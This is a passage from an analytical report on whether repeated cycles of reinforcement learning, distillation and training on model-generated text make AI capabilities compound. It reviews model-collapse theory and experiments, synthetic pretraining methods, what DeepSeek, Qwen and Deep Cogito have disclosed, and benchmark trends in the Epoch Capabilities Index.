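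Low information per attempt can't explain the poor scaling by itself. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more computation than pretraining to teach the same thing, its curve on a logarithmic chart would shift sideways but not flatten. The returns get worse only if the inefficiency grows during training. That may well happen, since reasoning models often write longer answers as they train, and each answer still produces only one result. Bits of information also differ in value, and a result on the model's own attempt at a difficult problem may teach it more than many predictions of routine text.

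Still, a comparison between training methods is consistent with Ord's argument. When Qwen's developers replaced one result per attempt with a teacher's score for every token, they got a better small model with about a tenth of the processor time, not counting the time spent on the teacher. This method requires a stronger teacher, so somebody still has to do reinforcement learning on the most capable models.

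How soon that becomes a problem depends on how much computation reinforcement learning uses at the start. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, DeepSeek's early reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining computation. A tenfold increase would bring it to 37.5% and raise the combined computation for pretraining and reinforcement learning by only about a third. A second tenfold increase would bring it to almost four times the pretraining computation and multiply the combined total by about three and a half. A third would multiply the total by about eight, and each later one by nearly ten.

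Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The first point is fair, because Ord's exchange rate comes from a few OpenAI charts, and ScaleRL shows how much the returns depend on the training recipe. The second does less to support the argument for compounding. Falling costs make each round more affordable, but if they fall because researchers find better training methods, the improvement comes from the research loop and would not follow from repeating the cycle with existing methods.

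## Training the next large model on generated text, and model collapse

Khatri and colleagues got much further with reinforcement learning when they started from a stronger base model. Once a cycle has exhausted the gains available from one base model, it needs a better one, and developers have mostly built better base models by pretraining on more text. Ord suggested that amplified answers could supply some of that text. But many researchers have found that models trained on other models' text get worse from one generation to the next, a problem called model collapse. Whether this threatens the cycle depends on how the developer makes the new text and what they do with the old text.

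### Why copies of copies lose variety

Collapse can happen even in a very simple statistical model. The first generation is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1. Each later generation is a normal distribution fitted to n new numbers drawn from the previous one. The fit uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable.

The fitted mean is always the centre of the sample, so the numbers lie slightly closer to it than to the true mean. This makes the fitted variance too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t generations, the expected variance is

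(1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, about 99% of the variance is left after one generation, 90% after ten and 37% after 100. The centre of the curve also drifts, because each sample's mean is slightly off and the next generation starts from there. After 100 generations, the expected squared drift is 0.63 times the original variance, which equals the amount of variance lost. The root-mean-square drift is therefore about 0.8 of the original curve's standard deviation.

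Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. The average variance over many runs then stays at 1, but only because a few runs have very large variances. In a typical run with n = 100, about 36% of the original variance is left after 100 generations. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. With a fixed sample size and unbiased estimates, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

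Sample size matters a great deal. With a million numbers per generation, 99.99% of the expected variance would survive 100 generations, so what a model learns about common words and phrases should hardly change when it trains on trillions of tokens. Rare material is much more easily lost. Suppose a fact appears five times in the training text, the model reproduces it at exactly that rate, and each new dataset is as long as the last. The fact has only a 0.7% chance of being absent from the next dataset, but a 42% chance of disappearing within ten generations, after which nothing in the procedure can restore it.

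A small amount of fresh data can keep the variance from collapsing. If 10 of every 100 numbers come from the original distribution and 90 from the latest fitted curve, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original value.

### Language and image experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. They then trained each later model on text generated by its predecessor, for nine generations, and ran the whole sequence five times.

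Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in the runs that used none of the original articles. In the runs that mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, it stayed between about 32 and 42. The second set of runs also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original text. Even the worst models predicted the articles far better than the original OPT-125m did.

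As the theory predicts, the later models wrote more of the text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, and rare material was disappearing. They were also becoming less accurate, and wrote some text that the first model would never have produced. For example, given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model continued by describing something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

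Some details of the experiment probably affected how fast this happened. The models generated text with beam search, which discards rare wording because it searches for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random. But every generated passage continued a passage from the original articles, which helped keep the models on the original subject. Shumailov and colleagues also started later generations from the model that performed best on real validation text, and they note that collapse could be worse without this.

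Image models show a similar pattern. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, compared three ways of training them: only on synthetic images, on synthetic images added to a fixed set of real ones, and with new real images added at every generation. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the last avoided degradation. Without enough new real images, either the quality or the variety of the generated images fell noticeably within a few generations.

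Keeping a fixed set of real data in the training mix can sometimes prevent collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes work by Bertrand and others in which models trained on real data plus the latest model's output avoided collapse, as long as the synthetic share was small.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

The main reply to these results is that developers don't normally throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that the training data for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. They compared training each generation only on new synthetic data with training it on that data plus all the earlier data.

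Their analysis of linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between some inputs and an output, explains why this makes a difference. Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of data points added per generation, and σ² the variance of the noise in the outputs. An earlier result by Dohmatob and others gives the test error after n generations when new data replace the old:

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

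When the data accumulate, the error is instead

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the training data when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the fitted line by 1/i as much as it would alone, and squaring this gives 1/i².

A larger dataset explains only part of the difference. If the developer discards all earlier data but generates a synthetic set that grows by T points each generation, the terms become 1/i instead of 1/i², and their sum grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

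| Generation | Old data replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic set | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also compared the two methods by training language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of stories in very simple English. For each generation, they trained a new model from scratch and had it write a dataset as large as the original. Replacing the earlier data with this new dataset raised the test error every time. By the eighth generation, a 125-million-parameter model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the new dataset was added to the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell, though the later models also had more training steps because their datasets were larger. A fully synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate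 still made the models worse, but more slowly than one of fixed size.

When the researchers accumulated data, the error also stayed flat for a model of molecule shapes. For a model that generated faces, the error still rose slowly, and the model stopped producing details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in TinyStories, so that test is limited evidence about human writing, which contains many more rare facts and styles.

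Models can avoid collapse without improving. In the regression, every generation adds to the error, so the first model is the best. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating the decline, where later models level off below the first, from preventing it, where they end up at least as good as the first. By this definition, accumulating data in the regression only mitigates the decline, because a model trained on a hundred times as much data still has 63% more error than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* cites work by Kazdan and others in which accumulating too much synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

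### Small synthetic shares

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and others, 2024) seems to contradict the accumulation result. It argues that mixing real and synthetic data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. It also finds that collapse is worse in larger models once the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data.

A simple average shows why a small share of faulty data can matter. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 0, but 1% of the data come from a faulty model that always gives 10. The average of a large dataset will be about 0.1, and collecting more data in the same proportions will not bring it closer to 0. The squared error from this fault is 0.01. If the noise has a variance of 1, chance would add about 0.01 to the squared error in a dataset of 100 points, but only 0.000001 in a dataset of a million.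 As the dataset grows, the faulty 1% therefore accounts for a larger share of the remaining error.

This is compatible with the accumulation result because the two groups use "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit over the generations. *Strong Model Collapse* uses it for error that more data can't remove, even in a single generation. A model whose error settles 63% above the first model's has avoided the first kind of collapse but may still have the second. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list three further meanings in the literature: producing only one or a few kinds of output, drifting towards uniformity, and amplifying the artefacts of earlier models.

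The result also assumes that the faults in the synthetic data are fixed. If each generation's model corrects some of them, later synthetic data will be closer to the truth. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, describe a simple version in which each generation moves a fraction α of the way back towards the true distribution. Ignoring sampling noise, the share of the original error left after t generations is

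(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_t)

If α falls through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, this product is 1/(t + 1), so the error approaches zero even though the corrections become very small. If α falls faster, through 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. A developer can therefore let the share of real data fall, but not too quickly.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) overstates the results on small synthetic shares by taking them as evidence of a separate obstacle to self-improvement, one that would affect even a system with perfect knowledge of itself. The theorems concern how well a model matches the original distribution, and *Strong Model Collapse* counts any data that deviate from that distribution as synthetic. A correct proof that no person has written and an essay with its mistakes removed both deviate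 from human text. Training on them could therefore count as damage by this measure, even though the purpose of the cycle is to produce such text.

The mathematics does apply to the cycle's mistakes. If a verifier keeps accepting the same wrong answer, more data of the same kind won't remove it. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* counts using a verifier to select synthetic data, as in work by Feng and others, as bringing in outside information. It adds that, as of 2024, nobody had found a closed loop without such information that fully prevented decline. But even a perfect verifier can only reject bad text, so it can't restore a rare fact that the model has stopped producing.

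### Larger models copying themselves

Most studies of collapse used very small models, while most reports of self-improvement used capable ones and carefully designed data. To find out which difference mattered, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, applied a deliberately simple procedure to capable models. They used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose original pretraining text is public. In each round, the model generated a billion tokens of text, either with no prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document, and then continued pretraining on that text. The table shows the average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

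| Model and prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no prompt | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B, no prompt | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The losses are small, and any one of them could be noise, but the average fell in all 18 rounds, including those with 3-token prompts. Perplexity on the original pretraining text also ended higher in all six series, although for the 13-billion-parameter model with no prompt it improved in the first round before getting worse.

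This is roughly what theory predicts. Zenil and colleagues point out that a model trained to copy its predecessor perfectly will simply be its predecessor. The training signal from a text x pushes the model's parameters in the direction that raises log p(x), written ∇ log p(x). If the model samples x from its own unaltered probabilities, the average push is

Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The starting model therefore gets no consistent direction from its own text, only the random error of a finite sample. Nothing in the procedure makes the text better than what the model would normally write, so there is nothing to distil.

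Nakamura and colleagues tried a crude filter. They had the 7-billion-parameter model write three times as much text as they needed, then tested keeping the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. Keeping the middle third worked best, but it left the average score unchanged at 59.9. A model's perplexity on its own text indicates how typical the text is, not whether it is true or useful.

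They also tested whether continued training itself caused the decline. Training the smaller model on a billion tokens of curated real text raised its average to 60.6, compared with 59.7 when it was trained on its own text under the same settings. For the larger model, the real text left the average unchanged at 65.3, while its own text lowered it to 64.5. So the quality of the text seems to explain the decline, though improving the larger model takes better text than this curated collection. GPT-4o rated samples of the original pretraining text above the smaller model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third.

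From this, Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably comes from pipelines into which people have built outside intelligence. Their experiment shows that the plain procedure fails, but it doesn't test any of those pipelines. "Outside intelligence" could also mean a stronger teacher, a proof checker or a good idea about what to generate, and these differ greatly in how far they would let a cycle run by itself.

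### Text designed for training

TinyStories is an example of designed data with a much stronger teacher. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write stories at a kindergarten reading level, and models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write coherent, simple English from them. The stories came to 470 million tokens, which is tiny by current standards. This worked because the text was chosen so that a small model could learn from it, much as Karpathy imagined for his perfect training set. But the small models only learned part of what GPT-4 could already do, so this is distillation and is not evidence about improving GPT-4.

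Rewriting existing text is closer to Karpathy's staircase. In *Self-Improving Pretraining*, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a strong post-trained model to rewrite pretraining text for a new model. The strong model also judges the new model's continuations of the text, which brings reinforcement learning into pretraining. They report strong gains in quality, safety, factual accuracy and reasoning. Some of these gains may again come from distillation, because the strong model exists before the new one starts training. The cycle raises capability only if the new model ends up better than the one that taught it.

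*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2026) generates training text without a stronger teacher model. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model how words within a document are related, but makes little use of the relations between documents. This method first trains a model to write one document given a related one, using only the pretraining collection. The model then writes many new documents based on existing ones, and a fresh model trains on the old and new documents together. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, stresses that the method uses no teacher model or human-written prompts, so all the model's knowledge of the world comes from the fixed collection.

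The experiments trained models with 3 and 6 billion parameters from scratch on up to a trillion tokens. The baseline used the same amount of training computation but repeated the original documents. The upper bound was a model trained on 20 times as many different real documents. The synthetic documents delivered up to 60% of the improvement that the extra real documents did. For example, if repetition scored 50 on a test and the larger collection scored 55, training on the synthetic documents would score as much as 53. The model that wrote them tended to pick out the central idea of a source and write something new about it, rather than just paraphrase the source.

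This is better evidence for the cycle than the other two results. Like Nakamura's models, these models learned from text that another model had written without help from a stronger one, but these improved. The difference is that researchers had found a kind of information missing from standard pretraining and designed a procedure to write it out. That discovery is part of the research loop, whereas the cycle would consist of repeating the procedure. The published gain comes from running it once.

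### Generated text as stored computation

Where does this improvement come from, if the new documents contain no new facts? A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to rule it out. Let X be the facts about the world, Y the text that a model learns from, and Z the text that it then writes. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. However cleverly the model processes its training text, the result can't reveal more about the world than the original did.

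In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025), Gwern replies that the theorem matters much less than it appears to, because no real model extracts everything from its data. His clearest example is chess. The short rules determine the best move in every position, so the games of Stockfish, a leading chess program, contain no information that the rules don't. But working out those moves from the rules takes an enormous search. A language model trained on Stockfish's games can learn to play fairly well without searching, because the games store the results of computation it would otherwise have to do itself.

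By the same argument, a model trained on the best of n answers learns to perform like n copies of itself working together. Zenil and colleagues doubt that language models can improve themselves without explicit programs or theories to test, but they accept this part of the argument. They treat the inequality as a limit on the information the data contain, and agree that a learner with limited resources can access more of that information by representing or searching the data differently.

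AlphaGo Zero is the strongest evidence for Gwern's argument, since it learned only from the rules and its own searches. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* extends the evidence to general text. Nakamura's results also fit, although generating a billion tokens took up to a day on a machine with eight processors. That time went into producing more text rather than improving it, so the model used no more computation on each sentence than it normally would.

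This argument has two limits. First, a student model can retain only what it can learn to reproduce. AlphaGo Zero's network stopped improving while it still played far worse alone than with search. Second, computation can't supply an unrecorded fact. A model may work out a theorem from axioms, but not the result of an experiment that nobody has run. This is why Song and colleagues found almost no gain from self-checking on trivia.

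The amount stored per chosen answer also grows slowly, because choosing one answer from n adds at most log₂ n bits. A developer can get up to ten bits from ten choices between two answers, which takes 20 answers in all, or from a single choice among 1,024. The single choice may still be worth more if it solves a problem that could not be solved otherwise, but each further bit from that problem requires twice as many answers.

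Some researchers train a model on structured text, in the form of correctly nested brackets, before training it on ordinary language. The brackets contain patterns but no facts. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tests this in several languages and finds that it doesn't always help either. Even with the same settings, a 308-million-parameter model learning Albanian gained about 7% in one run and 13% in another.

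Gwern also gives reasons other than stored computation to train on old models' outputs. Some outputs reflect private documents that a user pasted in, or books that the developer has since deleted from its collection. Others include a person's correction or are ones that somebody chose to publish. Such outputs add information from outside the new model's own data, but they depend on people using the systems, so a developer can't produce them just by running more searches.

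He is less convincing when he argues that the collapse results don't apply to any real training of language models, because developers never discard all their real data. Alemohammad and colleagues found decline even when training kept a fixed set of real images, and a small share of consistently wrong text can stop the error from falling below a certain level. The better defence is that the cycle selects and improves its generated text, which those experiments mostly didn't do.

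For the gains to compound, each new model would also have to find something in the next round that its predecessor couldn't. In chess, a better player can search further from the same rules and produce better games. A model that rewrites a fixed collection of documents may notice connections that the previous one missed, but it can't go beyond what those documents imply. How much they imply is unknown. Measuring it would take several rounds of synthesis and pretraining on the same collection, with equal computation for each round.

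## What successive commercial and open models show

Developers of commercial and open models rarely publish controlled tests of repeated cycles, but their technical reports show which steps they use. Most reports that mention distillation describe only that step, not a full cycle in which the resulting model becomes the starting point for the next cycle or supplies data for it.

### DeepSeek's chain of models

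DeepSeek has documented more of the process than most developers have. It made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to V3-Base, its 671-billion-parameter base model, without first training it on example answers. This raised the model's AIME 2024 score from about 16% to over 70%, but R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

For R1, DeepSeek collected a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning, including R1-Zero answers that people had cleaned up. It trained V3-Base on these and applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model generated many solutions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 good ones. It added 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions and other subjects. It then started again from V3-Base, trained it on the whole set, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

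R1 therefore came from two linked cycles, though R1-Zero supplied only part of a small dataset used in the first. As in ReST-EM, the developer restarted from the original base model each time, so only the data carried over.

DeepSeek also passed R1's reasoning on to its general chatbot, V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes distilling an R1-series model's habits of checking and reflection into V3 while controlling the length and style of its answers. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a secondary account, adds that the March 2025 update of V3 learned reasoning from R1 and creative writing from the older V2.5. These steps gave V3 an ability that R1 already had. DeepSeek claimed the best mathematics results for V3 only among models that don't use long reasoning.

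For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models with reinforcement learning, used their answers to train a general model, and then trained that model with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the company replaced that last stage with on-policy distillation. It trained specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, and a single student model learned from more than ten of them.

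The student learned from each teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, because DeepSeek found that scoring only the chosen tokens often made training unstable. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that leaving out the other tokens' probabilities may do more damage when a developer merges many specialists than when there is one teacher. Storing all the probabilities takes a lot of space, because with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a 10,000-token answer has 1.28 billion of them per teacher. DeepSeek instead stores the output of the teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them. For a model of V4-Pro's size, that output is 7,168 numbers per token, about an eighteenth as many.

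DeepSeek also tried to extend the process to work that is hard to check. The same model writes answers and judges them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both skills together. In terms of Sun's equations, this could help the verifier keep up with the solver. But the writer and judge share any blind spots, and the claim that the scoring is robust is DeepSeek's own.

| Model | Starting point | Data or signal from other models | Training after distillation |
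|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | None described | No distillation, only reinforcement learning |
| Intermediate R1 model | V3-Base | Some edited R1-Zero answers | Reinforcement learning |
| R1 | V3-Base | Selected answers from the intermediate model | Reinforcement learning |
| V3 | V3-Base | Reasoning from an R1-series model | Reinforcement learning |
| V3.2 | V3-Base after more pretraining | Answers from specialists | Mixed reinforcement learning |
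| V4 | New base models | Probabilities from more than ten specialists | None described |

Several of these models went through every step, but the longest clearly documented sequence in which one cycle fed the next is the two cycles that produced R1. V3.2 and V4 each started from a different base with new specialists. Earlier models may have supplied some of their training data, including V4's added data on agent tasks, but DeepSeek doesn't say where that data came from. For web text, however, it says it filters out batches of automatically generated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse.

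### What improved in DeepSeek's base models

V4 comes in a large version, V4-Pro, and a smaller one, V4-Flash. DeepSeek tested the base models of both versions and of V3.2 under the same conditions, before any specialist training.

| Test | V3.2 base | V4-Flash base | V4-Pro base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
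| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

V4-Pro's largest gain was in recalling facts, which a model can't work out by searching longer. Its mathematics score rose by 4 points, and of its two programming scores, one rose and the other fell. If selected answers from reasoning models had driven the improvement, mathematics and programming should have gained most. The results fit a larger model trained on more text better than they fit the cycle of training, distillation and retraining.

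V4-Pro also used about three times as much pretraining computation as V3, by the usual estimate (49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, against 37 billion and 14.8 trillion). V4-Flash used only about three-quarters as much as V3, yet its base model beat V3.2's on 17 of 24 tests. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training methods, which are mostly products of research and would not have come from repeating the V3 recipe.

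### Qwen, Meta and Google

Qwen's developers have documented using one generation's outputs to pretrain the next, a step that DeepSeek leaves unclear. They used Qwen2 models to write mathematics, code and other text for Qwen2.5's pretraining and filtered the results with scoring models. According to the Qwen3 report, they used Qwen2.5 models, including versions specialised in mathematics and code, to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and programs for Qwen3.

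This is the closest public match to Karpathy's staircase, with two successive handovers. It doesn't provide a gain ratio, because the developers also changed their methods and doubled the total pretraining text, from about 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 to 36 trillion for Qwen3. To measure what the generated text contributed, they would have had to train another Qwen3 with that text replaced by an equal amount of other text.

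Meta and Google mainly describe distillation from large models to smaller ones. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, as a student of the two-trillion-parameter Behemoth. Google used distillation to pretrain its open Gemma 3 models and the smaller Gemini 2.5 models. Each of these is a single step that makes a good model cheaper to run, and the developers don't report using the students to produce a better teacher.

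### What closed developers have disclosed

Gwern inferred that OpenAI built o1 mainly to train o3, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about o3's data to confirm or refute this. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck described using the previous generation of models to create training data for the new one. This confirms that OpenAI uses the practice, but Bubeck didn't say how much it helped, so it doesn't show that the gains grow with each generation.

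Gwern also suggested that Anthropic had kept a larger Claude model private and distilled it into the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contradicted this in January 2025, writing that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. Gwern's suspicion that Google's small, fast Flash models came from larger ones is better supported, since Google has described distilling models of that size.

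A small performance gap between two models is weak evidence that one was distilled from the other. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as new OpenAI models in November 2026. OpenAI could have distilled Sol from Astra, but it could also have trained the two separately with similar data and methods.

### More reinforcement learning on a finished model

The effect of further training is easier to see in SWE-2, a model from Cognition, which makes AI coding tools. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how Cognition built it by applying reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3's developers had already trained it heavily with reinforcement learning for coding, but Cognition still raised its score from 44.2% to 50.0% on one coding benchmark and from 21.5% to 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks.

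Ten weeks later, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported much larger gains. On the slightly different Terminal-Bench 4.1, SWE-2 scored 24.2% and SWE-2.1 scored 50.0%. If the two releases were treated as successive rounds, the gain would have grown from 5.8 points to 25.8, a ratio of more than 4.

Cognition describes both SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 as products of reinforcement learning on K3, so SWE-2.1 doesn't appear to be a second round built on SWE-2. Cognition attributes much of the improvement to training for general intelligence and longer tasks. Gains across a series of releases can therefore seem to compound when they come from a change of method rather than a repeated cycle. The improvement also shows that a heavily trained model can still gain a lot from reinforcement learning, at least in coding.

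### Deep Cogito's claim to run the cycle

Deep Cogito, a small company in San Francisco, says it trains models by iterated distillation and amplification. In April 2025 it released its first models, which have 3 to 70 billion parameters and are built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen base models. For amplification, Deep Cogito used methods similar to step-by-step reasoning, answer checking and sampling several responses. It says the method works on all kinds of tasks, including those without checkable answers.

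Deep Cogito reported that its 70-billion-parameter model beat Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, and that a small team had developed the whole set of models in about 75 days. The comparison with the Llama models doesn't show how much the repeated rounds contributed. Measuring that would require scores from the same model after each round, and Deep Cogito doesn't say how many rounds it ran.

*Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), also by Deep Cogito, followed in July with three models based on Llama and a 671-billion-parameter model based on one of DeepSeek's. For the largest, Deep Cogito rewarded good reasoning steps as well as good final answers. It said this model matched the latest version of R1 with reasoning chains 60% shorter, but fell slightly short of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. Deep Cogito's first eight model sizes cost less than $3.5 million in total, including data and experiments.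 The company called the result a proof of concept for self-improvement that it planned to scale up later.

The next release, v2.1 in November 2025, did not build on v2, the model from July. Both started from DeepSeek's November 2024 base model, according to a footnote in Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025). In *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company"*, The Decoder guessed that this was R1-Lite, because V3-Base wasn't public until December, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* page lists V3-Base. Deep Cogito's announcement describes supervision of the reasoning process and doesn't mention iterated distillation and amplification. Together AI, which hosts the model, still uses that name for the method on its *Cogito v2.1 671B* page, while OpenRouter's *Deep Cogito* page describes it as self-play with reinforcement learning.

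Although v2.1 started from an older base, it could still be part of a chain if v2 supplied data for it, as the intermediate model did for R1. Deep Cogito hasn't said that v2 did. The European Open Source AI Index found no sources for the data used in v2.1's final training, so outsiders can't tell how much came from the company's own models and how much from stronger ones.

The published scores differ too. Together AI reports that v2.1 scored 89.5% on AIME 2025, while Design for Online's *Deep Cogito* page, which credits Artificial Analysis and Hugging Face for its data, gives 72.7%. The settings may have differed, but the choice of figure affects how much v2.1 appears to improve on R1, which DeepSeek built from V3-Base ten months earlier and which scored 70.0% in Qwen's tests. With the lower figure, the gain is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. Artificial Analysis, on its Japanese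 page for *Cogito v2.1*, no longer gives an overall score and notes that the model has no public interface for testing.

The evidence for shorter reasoning is better. Deep Cogito's chart, which The Decoder reproduced, gives an average of 4,894 tokens per answer for v2.1 and 9,178 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Distillation can plausibly shorten answers in this way, as Fan's experiments with repeated layers did on school mathematics. But shorter answers alone don't show that the limit of what a model can do has risen. LLM Reference's *Deep Cogito* page, last reviewed in June 2026, still listed v2.1 as the company's latest release, so the company's plan to scale up the method had not yet produced a public test.

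### The overall rate of improvement

Even if developers keep the details private, strongly compounding gains should eventually show up in the results of the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, estimating each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks. Globaia explains that Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores have meaning, and that older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch updates the index.

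Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found linear growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year over the same period. That gap probably overstates what reinforcement learning added, because developers were also putting most of their effort into reasoning models.

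The gain ratio for the two years since then, roughly estimated, is close to 1. The best reasoning model scored 136.6 in September 2024 (o1-mini), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). The top score therefore rose by 14.8 points a year in the first period and 15.8 in the second, a ratio of 1.07. But Epoch's 90% confidence interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0. That uncertainty alone allows ratios from 0.84 to 1.19, so the gains could be shrinking or compounding.

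Shorter intervals are even less reliable. The score rose by 4.4 points in the four months from o1 to o3, and by 2.9 points in slightly less time from o3 to GPT-5. In early August 2025, this slowdown could have looked like the start of a plateau, but the 17-point rise to Astra followed. Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the index in figures from November 2026, but this compares the two companies and doesn't show whether the leading score is rising faster.

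The record counts against the more dramatic versions of the argument. If each year's gain had been twice the one before, the second period would have added about 32 points instead of 17. Progress seems instead to have sped up once and then continued at a steady rate. Gwern had feared a one-time jump followed by a return to the old rate, but the index hasn't shown that either.

Developers greatly increased the computation they used over this period, so steady gains in points don't mean that inputs were steady. Capability could also still be compounding on another scale, as in Hex, where each equal gain in Elo multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor.

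### Cheaper models and the lag of open ones

The cost of a given level of ability has fallen much faster than the best score has risen. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. A separate Epoch study found that the price of matching a fixed benchmark score fell by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task. In a recent example, Cognition says SWE-2 came within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on a coding benchmark at 64% lower cost.

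Distillation probably accounts for some of this. It can also make software progress look faster than it is, because the computation counted for training a student model usually excludes the computation its teacher required. Karpathy's more modest argument also predicts falling prices, and they would occur even if the largest models had stopped improving.

If each new model made its successor improve faster, the leading developers should pull further ahead of the others. DeepSeek put V4 about three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the United States about seven months ahead of China in the spring of 2026, with ten times as much computing power. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) cites an October estimate of 6.5 months from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. These figures use different definitions,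 but they give no sign of a rapidly growing lead.

Gains could still be compounding while the lag stays steady if the followers learn from the leaders' outputs. Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress estimate that a sixteenfold advantage in training computation should give the United States a 13-month lead, and that distillation from American models lets Chinese developers recover about half of it. At 14 index points a year, half the lead would be more than 7 points. The estimate depends on how well computation can be converted into months. China's embassy has rejected accusations of this kind against Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. The leaders may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

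### Separating the cycle from everything else

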